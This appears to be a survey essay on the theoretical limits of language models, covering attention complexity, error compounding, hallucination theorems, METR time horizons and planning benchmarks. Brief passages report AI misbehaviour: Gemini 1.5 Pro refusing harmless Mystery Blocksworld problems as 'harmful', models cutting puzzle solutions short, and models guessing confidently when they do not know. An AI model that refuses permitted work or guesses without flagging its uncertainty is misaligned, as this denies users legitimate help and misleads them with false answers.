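With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the greatest length tested, 128, including parity and finding paths, but not binary addition, bracket matching or one version of looking up several positions at once. Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format probably caused the bracket failures, since the model had to list every symbol that could legally follow each point in the string. In binary addition, 3% to 25% of answers ran out of space, depending on the format, but excluding them would not have changed any grade.

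GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is no longer among the strongest models, but its results show that we can infer little from a limit on one pass about a model that can write out its steps. When critics use the circuit bounds to argue that language models cannot reason, the bounds are *true as proved but not reaching the capability claimed*. They are still useful for deciding which questions a model should work through before answering.

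### Attention and the cost of satisfiability

Standard attention compares every position in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. Many researchers have looked for a faster method, but in 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that no method can compute attention, even approximately, in substantially less than quadratic time unless the *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH) is false.

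SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. SETH is, roughly, the hypothesis that no algorithm does substantially better once the conditions in the formula can involve many variables.

Satisfiability can be linked to attention by splitting the variables into two halves and listing every choice of values for each half, along with the conditions each choice fails to satisfy. The formula can be true if some choice from one list can be paired with a choice from the other so that no condition fails in both. Each list has 2ⁿᐟ² entries, so checking every pair takes 2ⁿ comparisons. Attention compares pairs of positions in a similar way, so it can carry out this search. A much faster way to compute attention would therefore give a much faster algorithm for satisfiability,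 which would contradict SETH.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that solves a basic form of satisfiability in less than exponential time. Anthropic published another. These algorithms refute the exponential time hypothesis and therefore the stronger SETH. The reduction by Keles and colleagues is still valid, but it now shows only that fast attention would imply something we already know is possible.

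This doesn't provide a fast method for computing attention, because the reduction works in only one direction. Theorists could still assume that finding a matching pair in two lists takes quadratic time, and the old conclusion would follow, but SETH was the main reason to believe that assumption. In any case, quadratic time increases the computation attention needs without limiting what it can do, and developers have supplied that computation for texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

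The circuit bounds on a single pass do not depend on SETH, and its refutation does not directly make TC0 and NC1 more likely to be equal. The refutation does show that a hypothesis can support a large body of work for decades and still be false, which is a reason to keep the proved and conjectured rows of the first table separate.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that producing human-like intelligence by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the computation required grows so fast that it soon becomes impossible in practice. Their argument covers every kind of machine learning, not only transformers.

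Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with ideal data, who can draw as many examples as needed of situations and the ways people might behave in them. The engineer has to find a program of limited length whose behaviour is human-like at least slightly more often than chance. They show that an efficient method for doing this would also solve a problem already known to be hard, that of distinguishing data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts noticeably better than guessing. An efficient solution to that problem would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which hardly any computer scientist thinks possible. The October 2026 algorithms do not change this, because they are still too slow to count as efficient in this sense. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys".

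Michael Guerzhoy replied later the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof reaches the hard problem only if the engineer's method works for any pattern of situations and behaviour the proof supplies. Human behaviour is much more specific than an arbitrary pattern, and it may have regularities that make it easier to learn. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for each learning system's *inductive biases*, which make some patterns easier for it to learn than others.

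The objection seems decisive, because the proof uses no fact about people that would make their behaviour one of the hard cases. The same reasoning would imply that translation and image recognition are intractable to learn, yet neural networks have learned both. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that, if the usual conjecture holds, no efficient method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour. To apply that result to human-like intelligence, they would have to show that human behaviour is among the patterns that are hard to learn.

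## Accumulating errors and unavoidable hallucination

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer overcome the limits of a single pass, but it also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Yann LeCun has used this point to argue against *autoregressive* models, which produce one token at a time and read their own output. In September 2025 he told a seminar at New York University that such models "are doomed" and "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

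### One wrong token in a thousand

LeCun pictured all possible texts as a tree in which only some branches are correct answers. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the correct branches. If the model can never return to them, an answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays on them, which has probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 5,000, that is about 0.7%. Better training can reduce e, but LeCun held that it can't make e zero. On this view, the only solution is a model that does not generate text token by token.

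Nobody disputes the multiplication in the error-compounding argument. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists the argument's assumptions: errors are independent of one another, the error rate is the same at every position, and the model never recovers from an error.

The last assumption matters most. If the model corrects 99% of its errors, only one token in 100,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance that a 5,000-token answer is correct rises from 0.7% to about 95%.

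| Tokens in the answer | Correct with no repair | Correct with 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 50,000 | practically 0% | 61% |
| 500,000 | practically 0% | 0.7% |

Correcting errors at this rate lets the model write a hundred times as much at the same risk. The chance that the whole output is correct still falls as the output gets longer, but much more slowly.

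Independence is also doubtful. A model that gets one answer in a thousand entirely wrong, and the rest entirely right, has the same average error rate per token, yet 99.9% of its answers are correct. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption, and Lex Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth.

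*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption of a constant error rate. It argues that grammar and context largely determine most tokens, so errors concentrate in a few "key" tokens where the model makes a real choice. Concentration alone would not make long outputs more reliable, since 50 key tokens with a 10% error rate each are slightly more likely to contain an error than 5,000 tokens with a 0.1% rate. The paper predicts a slower decline in reliability because it also assumes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. That seems plausible for a long explanation of one idea, but less so for a long program, where every new part requires new decisions.

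The failure rate could also rise as the text gets longer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a case in which each error makes later ones a little more likely, so the failure rate compounds. If it starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of its current value at each step, it reaches 0.27% by step 100 and about 2% by step 300. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not estimate the real ones.

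### Whether models recover

A language model can't delete a token it has written. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of such models and proposes a training method that lets them erase faulty steps. But a model can also correct a mistake without erasing it, by writing that the step was wrong, redoing it, and basing its answer on the corrected version.

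*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a more formal version of LeCun's argument, but it assumes that a model can't recover from an error in this way. It measures the distance between the model's output and a reference text so that later tokens can never reduce it. This is a reasonable way to judge a recitation but not a chain of thought, because a model that got a sum wrong and then corrected it would still be counted as wrong, even if its final answer was right.

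Reasoning models do correct themselves. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a model it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers began pausing partway through problems to rework earlier steps, without having been shown how.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models can carry out a task without making a mistake. They gave each model the plan and the knowledge it needed, so it only had to carry out the steps. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. This is evidence against the assumption that errors are independent, and it strengthens LeCun's case. Making the models larger did not fix the problem. Letting them think before answering reduced it and also let them carry out much longer tasks in one go.

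Sinha and colleagues also point out that the exponential formula LeCun uses to predict failure implies rapid progress whenever the error rate falls. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it can finish 693 steps with the same odds. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore lets the model handle a task ten times as long.

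Today's models often write far more than 5,000 tokens. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 123,000 tokens per task across nine tests. If it made one fatal error per thousand tokens, it would practically never finish a task of that length. Yet it solved 64% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line jobs. If those jobs took about the average number of tokens, it made only about four fatal errors per million tokens. It probably made plenty of other mistakes in most of the jobs, but when a program crashes, an agent can see that something is wrong and fix it.

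### Tasks that take people a week

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time humans need to complete tasks at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an agent try each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time.

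The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. The parts of a long task must depend on one another, as when a programmer debugs a complex system and each fix exposes a new fault. Early errors ought to do the most harm in this kind of work.

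In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR added longer tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months.

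The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra's 12-hour figure had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had to guess how long people would need for some of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but hardly changed the doubling time. An error of that size would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours, and even 17 hours is twenty times the horizon of March 2025.

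METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips decided the outcome and every task gave even odds, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore seem to have come from something in the task that the model could not do, rather than from random slips.

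*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers similar evidence for short tasks. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

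METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the gap to training, since developers can automatically reward a model for a correct program but not for a good research idea. Difficulty repairing errors may also contribute, because a model that chose a dull direction two days earlier gets no crash or failed test to reveal the mistake.

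### What is left of the argument for very long tasks

If unrepaired errors occur at a constant rate, however low, the chance of success still falls exponentially with task length. On that assumption, an agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks only up to about 13 hours long, and 99% only up to about 35 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. GPT-5's results suggest that the assumption is too simple, but someone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time should still expect a much shorter limit than the 50% horizon.

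Ordinary work also seems harder than benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and some of its mistakes take a long time to discover.

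Uncorrected errors would accumulate in any long task, not only in generating text one token at a time. A person who made one uncorrected mistake in every thousand decisions would also fail at any large enough project, and so would a robot that planned in some other way. People cope by checking their work, and so do AI systems, most strictly in long proofs that a computer verifies line by line. The formula is most relevant when a single error ruins the result and nothing reveals it, as could happen when a model writes out thousands of moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a board to check them on. The formula is true as proved, but it does not show that autoregressive models in general lack the claimed capability, because that argument assumes models cannot recover from errors, and they can.

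### Two proofs that models must hallucinate

LeCun also claimed that these models cannot be made factual. Theorists have proved that *hallucination*, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, is unavoidable in two different senses.

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, gives one proof from computability theory, the study of what any program can do. All language models that answer within some time limit can be put in a numbered list, and so can all possible questions. The paper then defines a world where the right answer to question 1 is something model 1 doesn't say, the right answer to question 2 is something neither model 1 nor model 2 says, and so on. In this world, every model is wrong about the question that shares its number and every question after it.

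The proof is correct and covers question-answering programs of any design. But its "facts" are true only because they were chosen to contradict the models. It therefore shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, but not how often a model will be wrong in the real one. It has the same weakness as the general limit on reasoning that Arkoudas set aside in the case against GPT-4. It also counts every answer other than the right one as a hallucination, including "I don't know", and hardly anyone else uses the word that way.

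The statistical proof is more interesting because it applies to ordinary facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. No one can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's.

Suppose a model's training text contains many sentences that each give a person's birthday, and a fifth of them are about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. By an old statistical rule, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be missing from the training text. (Ecologists similarly infer that if many species in a sample appear only once, many more probably did not appear at all.) A model that imitates the text faithfully must therefore give a new birthday about a fifth of the time. Nothing in the training text indicates which new birthdays are true, and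 for each person 364 of 365 possible dates are false. So nearly a fifth of the model's birthday sentences will be false, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

Kalai and Vempala call a model *calibrated* when it imitates text faithfully, producing each kind of statement about as often as real text does. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in their framework is any statement that the source of the training text could have produced. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The framework also assumes that the model writes freely rather than answering a question.

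*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, extends the analysis to models that respond to prompts. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none got the title or the year right. Their result also covers models that reason or search for documents, and it does not depend on transformers or on predicting the next word. If it is an argument against language models, it therefore applies equally to any replacement LeCun would propose.

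The statistical version gives a minimum error rate, but only for a certain kind of fact and only for a model that keeps imitating its training text. The minimum depends on how many of the facts are rare. A developer can deliberately stop this imitation by training the model to say "I don't know" where real text would have given a date. The model is then no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense, so the minimum does not apply to it. A simple program that looks up answers in a checked database, and otherwise declines to answer, would never state a falsehood.

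### Wrong guesses from 4% to 59%

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess when they could decline because of the way developers test them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns none, so developers who train for high scores train models to guess.

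In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present a test, built for Artificial Analysis, that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average, and a model raises its expected score by guessing only when it is more than 50% sure. The hard questions cover fields such as law, health and software, and have short, exact answers. The model has no search or other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident.

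Artificial Analysis also uses the test to calculate a *hallucination rate*. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which include those it answered partly correctly or not at all. In autumn 2026 the rate among leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at 50%.

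It is easy to misread these figures. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. A model that knew 99 answers out of 100 and guessed wrong on the last would have a rate of 100%, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The published scores allow a fuller comparison for three of the models, with all figures as shares of the whole test:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
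|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |

Opus 5.5 gave considerably more correct answers than Argon, but also about eight times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A lawyer who has to check every citation anyway may prefer Opus, while someone who will act on the answers without checking them is safer with Argon.

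The rates are a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use, where most questions are easier and the chatbot can search the web. They also don't cover other kinds of invention, such as misreporting a document the user supplied. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once.

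These figures still show that the theorems don't fix a single rate of hallucination. Argon gets some answers wrong, and no theorem guarantees that a useful model can reach zero. But when Argon can't answer a question correctly, it nearly always declines to answer, which a reader of the title *Hallucination is Inevitable* would probably not expect. The rate also doesn't always fall as models improve. Carbon answered ten percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor. How readily a model guesses seems to depend a good deal on what its developer rewards.

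## Planning and long puzzles

In a planning test, a system receives a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and has to produce a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models cannot do this by themselves and cannot reliably check a plan either. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, calls what the models do *approximate retrieval*. On this view, a model produces something that resembles the plans in its training text without working out whether it will succeed.

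Most of the evidence came from test scores, but Kambhampati and colleagues also gave an architectural reason. A language model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, and they wrote that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". This informal argument resembles the limits on a single forward pass, which chain of thought can overcome. Kambhampati and colleagues had tried chain-of-thought prompts and found them largely ineffective. They said in a footnote that adding a chain of thought changes the original prompt or training. With that qualification, success with chain of thought would not refute the claim, but the claim would cover only models that answer directly.

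### Blocks under strange names

The main test was Blocksworld, a task from the same group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022). A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. It has four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. Suppose block C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Once C is on the table, putting A on B would achieve half the goal, but A would have to come off again before B could go onto C. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

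Kambhampati and colleagues thought many reports of planning ability had overlooked conflicts between parts of a goal. A model's plan for a wedding may look fine because nobody tries to execute it line by line, but in Blocksworld a program can check every action.

PlanBench's 600 standard problems have three to five blocks, and none needs more than 16 actions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved none of the five-block problems. GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600.

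*Mystery Blocksworld* restates Blocksworld problems in different words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and one block "craves" another instead of resting on it. The prompt still states all the rules. A *classical planner*, a program that searches systematically through possible sequences of actions, does equally well on both versions because its search never uses the meaning of the words. A model that retrieves familiar plans should do much worse on the renamed version. In *Communications of the ACM*, Kambhampati compared the difficulty of telling reasoning from retrieval to a problem with job interviews. Asking why manhole covers are round may have tested candidates' reasoning at first, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

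GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised problems. This is strong evidence that it relied on the familiar words, but weaker evidence that it couldn't plan at all, because words like "attack" are misleading as well as unfamiliar and would probably confuse people too. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems on the grounds that a reply would be harmful. Other versions of the test avoid this difficulty by using meaningless labels. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for instance, replaces "stack" with "act3".

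### A checker in the loop

Kambhampati and colleagues still saw a use for language models in planning. In their *LLM-Modulo* design, the model proposes a plan, a separate program checks it and reports any errors, and the model tries again. The user sees only plans that pass, so those plans are correct as long as the checker's description of the world is accurate. The system may still fail to find a plan, because the model may never propose a good one.

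With up to 15 rounds of feedback, this design raised the success rate to 82% in Blocksworld but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed anything plausible. The separate checker mattered, because GPT-4's results got worse when it checked its own answers to a colouring puzzle, in which connected points must have different colours. It failed to recognise correct answers it had already found and replaced them with wrong ones.

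### From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) soon tested it on the same problems, and *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) added results for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each system solved without a worked example in the prompt.

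| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Cost of 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | $1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | $42.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 582 | 256 | $2.07 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 600 | 600 | – |

Valmeekam and colleagues also made a new disguise out of random strings, in case the old one was in o1-preview's training data. o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems. But it solved only 26 of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. Fast Downward took about an eighth of a second per problem, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld and 83 on the disguised version.

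In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* still found that even the best of nine language models did not plan robustly. The strongest evidence of progress since then comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), who generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. Any valid plan counted, however long. A disguised version of the problems replaced every name with a random string.

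| System | Ordinary names (360 problems) | Disguised names (360 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did better than Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, and nearly matched it even with the names disguised. In four of the domains, Gemini often recognised the puzzle despite the disguise, so it may have remembered something useful about similar puzzles. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, which is hard to explain as retrieval of familiar plans.

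Results differed greatly between domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, compared with 31 for the best classical planner. It solved 16 problems about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

Two other results support the same conclusion. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, solved an average of about 97% of problems across four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a set of large Blocksworld tasks, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 13 within the five-minute limit. But the researchers had chosen those problems to overwhelm classical planners, so the result is weak evidence about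 which method is better in general.

Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). In one series, Gemini 3 Pro had to take one block from each of up to 220 towers and build a new tower from them. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 such blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. Overall, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this series and found the shortest plan for 21%. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that the model follows the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision.

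These problems can also be solved by a simple method, uncovering each block in turn and building the new tower from the bottom up. When Bohnet and colleagues put two of the required blocks in each tower, that method no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini solved about as many problems as before but found the shortest plan for only 10%. It seems to have learned a good method for Blocksworld rather than a general way of finding shortest plans. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding them.

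Classical planners also need far less computing power and memory. The ones in Corrêa and colleagues' test ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A classical planner is probably the better first choice for anyone who has a formal description of the problem. A language model is more useful when the description is incomplete or in ordinary English.

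### What Kambhampati's group revised

Kambhampati's group accepted early on that reasoning models were different. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner, and supposed that o1 had a fundamentally different architecture. A year later, after DeepSeek had published the details of R1, Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledged that R1 had the same architecture as any other language model and differed only in its training.

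These two concessions refute the architectural version of the claim. No language model before R1 had solved even 5% of Mystery Blocksworld. R1 solved 43% without any change of architecture, and later models have done much better.

Kambhampati and colleagues still recommend keeping the external checker, because a language model can't guarantee that its plan is correct. They also argue that checkers explain much of the progress, since developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program has verified. In their view, this gradually turns reasoning into retrieval. They are right that checkers are important in training, but a checker used only during training is not a component the model lacks when it answers a user's question.

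The remaining disagreement is largely about what happens inside the model. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati calls the text of a chain of thought "mumblings" that help a model find an answer, as a person might mutter to jog their memory. Kambhampati's lab found that replacing correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. This is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't show that the model can't plan. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 actions for a newly generated problem about lifts. If that counts as approximate retrieval, the term is no longer much use for predicting what a model will fail to do.

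Kambhampati's idea of an *inference horizon* is easier to test. The idea is that training teaches a model to follow a procedure only up to a certain length, beyond which the model should start to fail. Other researchers had already looked for such failures by making ordinary problems larger or changing their wording.

### Longer multiplications and smaller kiwis

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each calculation as a network of small steps to measure how many steps it took and which ones a model got wrong. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on numbers of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones,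 even when they also trained it to write out the working.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers solve such problems by matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen, without learning the general method. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the chance of an error approaches 100% as a problem grows. Like LeCun's formula, this proof assumes that the model does not correct its errors.

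Later work showed that the four-digit limit came from training. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small, which is far smaller than GPT-3, to multiply by training it on examples with the steps written out, then removing those steps a few at a time. It could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. Deng also reported that o1 could multiply numbers of about nine digits with fair accuracy. Neither result shows that a model trained on short multiplications will learn to do much longer ones, so that finding in *Faith and Fate* still holds for the models it tested.

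*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested language models on grade-school math word problems. They turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals. GPT-4o lost 0.3 percentage points, while some smaller models lost several. Scores also varied from one version of the test to another, partly by chance. A model that gets 90% of such questions right will typically vary by about three points on a test of 100 questions.

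A second test, which added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer, had a larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. With remarks like this, one small model's score fell by about 65 points, GPT-4o's by about 32 and o1-preview's by 17.5.

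Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The kiwi problem shows that the models had learned to use every number they were given, probably because nearly every number in a school problem matters. But schoolchildren learn the same habit, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. The smaller drop in accuracy for o1-preview also suggests that the habit depends on training. Reasoning models have since reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would be very surprising if they could only copy steps from familiar problems.

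### Apple's four puzzles

Several of the same researchers returned to the question with puzzles whose size they could control. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** Swap the red and blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards.
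- **River Crossing:** Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks, as in Blocksworld.

Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size. On the easiest puzzles, models without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but both kinds scored close to zero at larger sizes.

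The size at which this collapse happened varied widely between puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but almost never succeeded with eight, which need 255. Models failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which needs 24 moves. They mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice with them.

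Three other findings made Shojaee and colleagues doubt that the models were reasoning. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. And Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier in a harder puzzle, before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

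### Too many moves and too few seats

To move n disks in Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the smaller n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk so doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write a move. At that rate, eight disks take about 2,600 tokens, 12 take 41,000 and 13 take 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Claude could produce.

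Models also declined to write out long solutions. One wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An automatic grader counts this as a failure, although stopping early is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the pattern. Such refusals could also explain the shorter chains of thought on the largest puzzles.

The River Crossing test had a plainer fault, which is that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the comment, much of which Claude Opus had written, was a joke full of errors. Lawsen had already corrected some of its arithmetic, but its point about impossible puzzles is right. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

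They also replied that neither fault explains the main result. Models usually failed the river puzzle even with three pairs, which is solvable. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40, long before the model ran out of space. R1 also collapsed when it always chose the most probable token, so random sampling was not the cause either.

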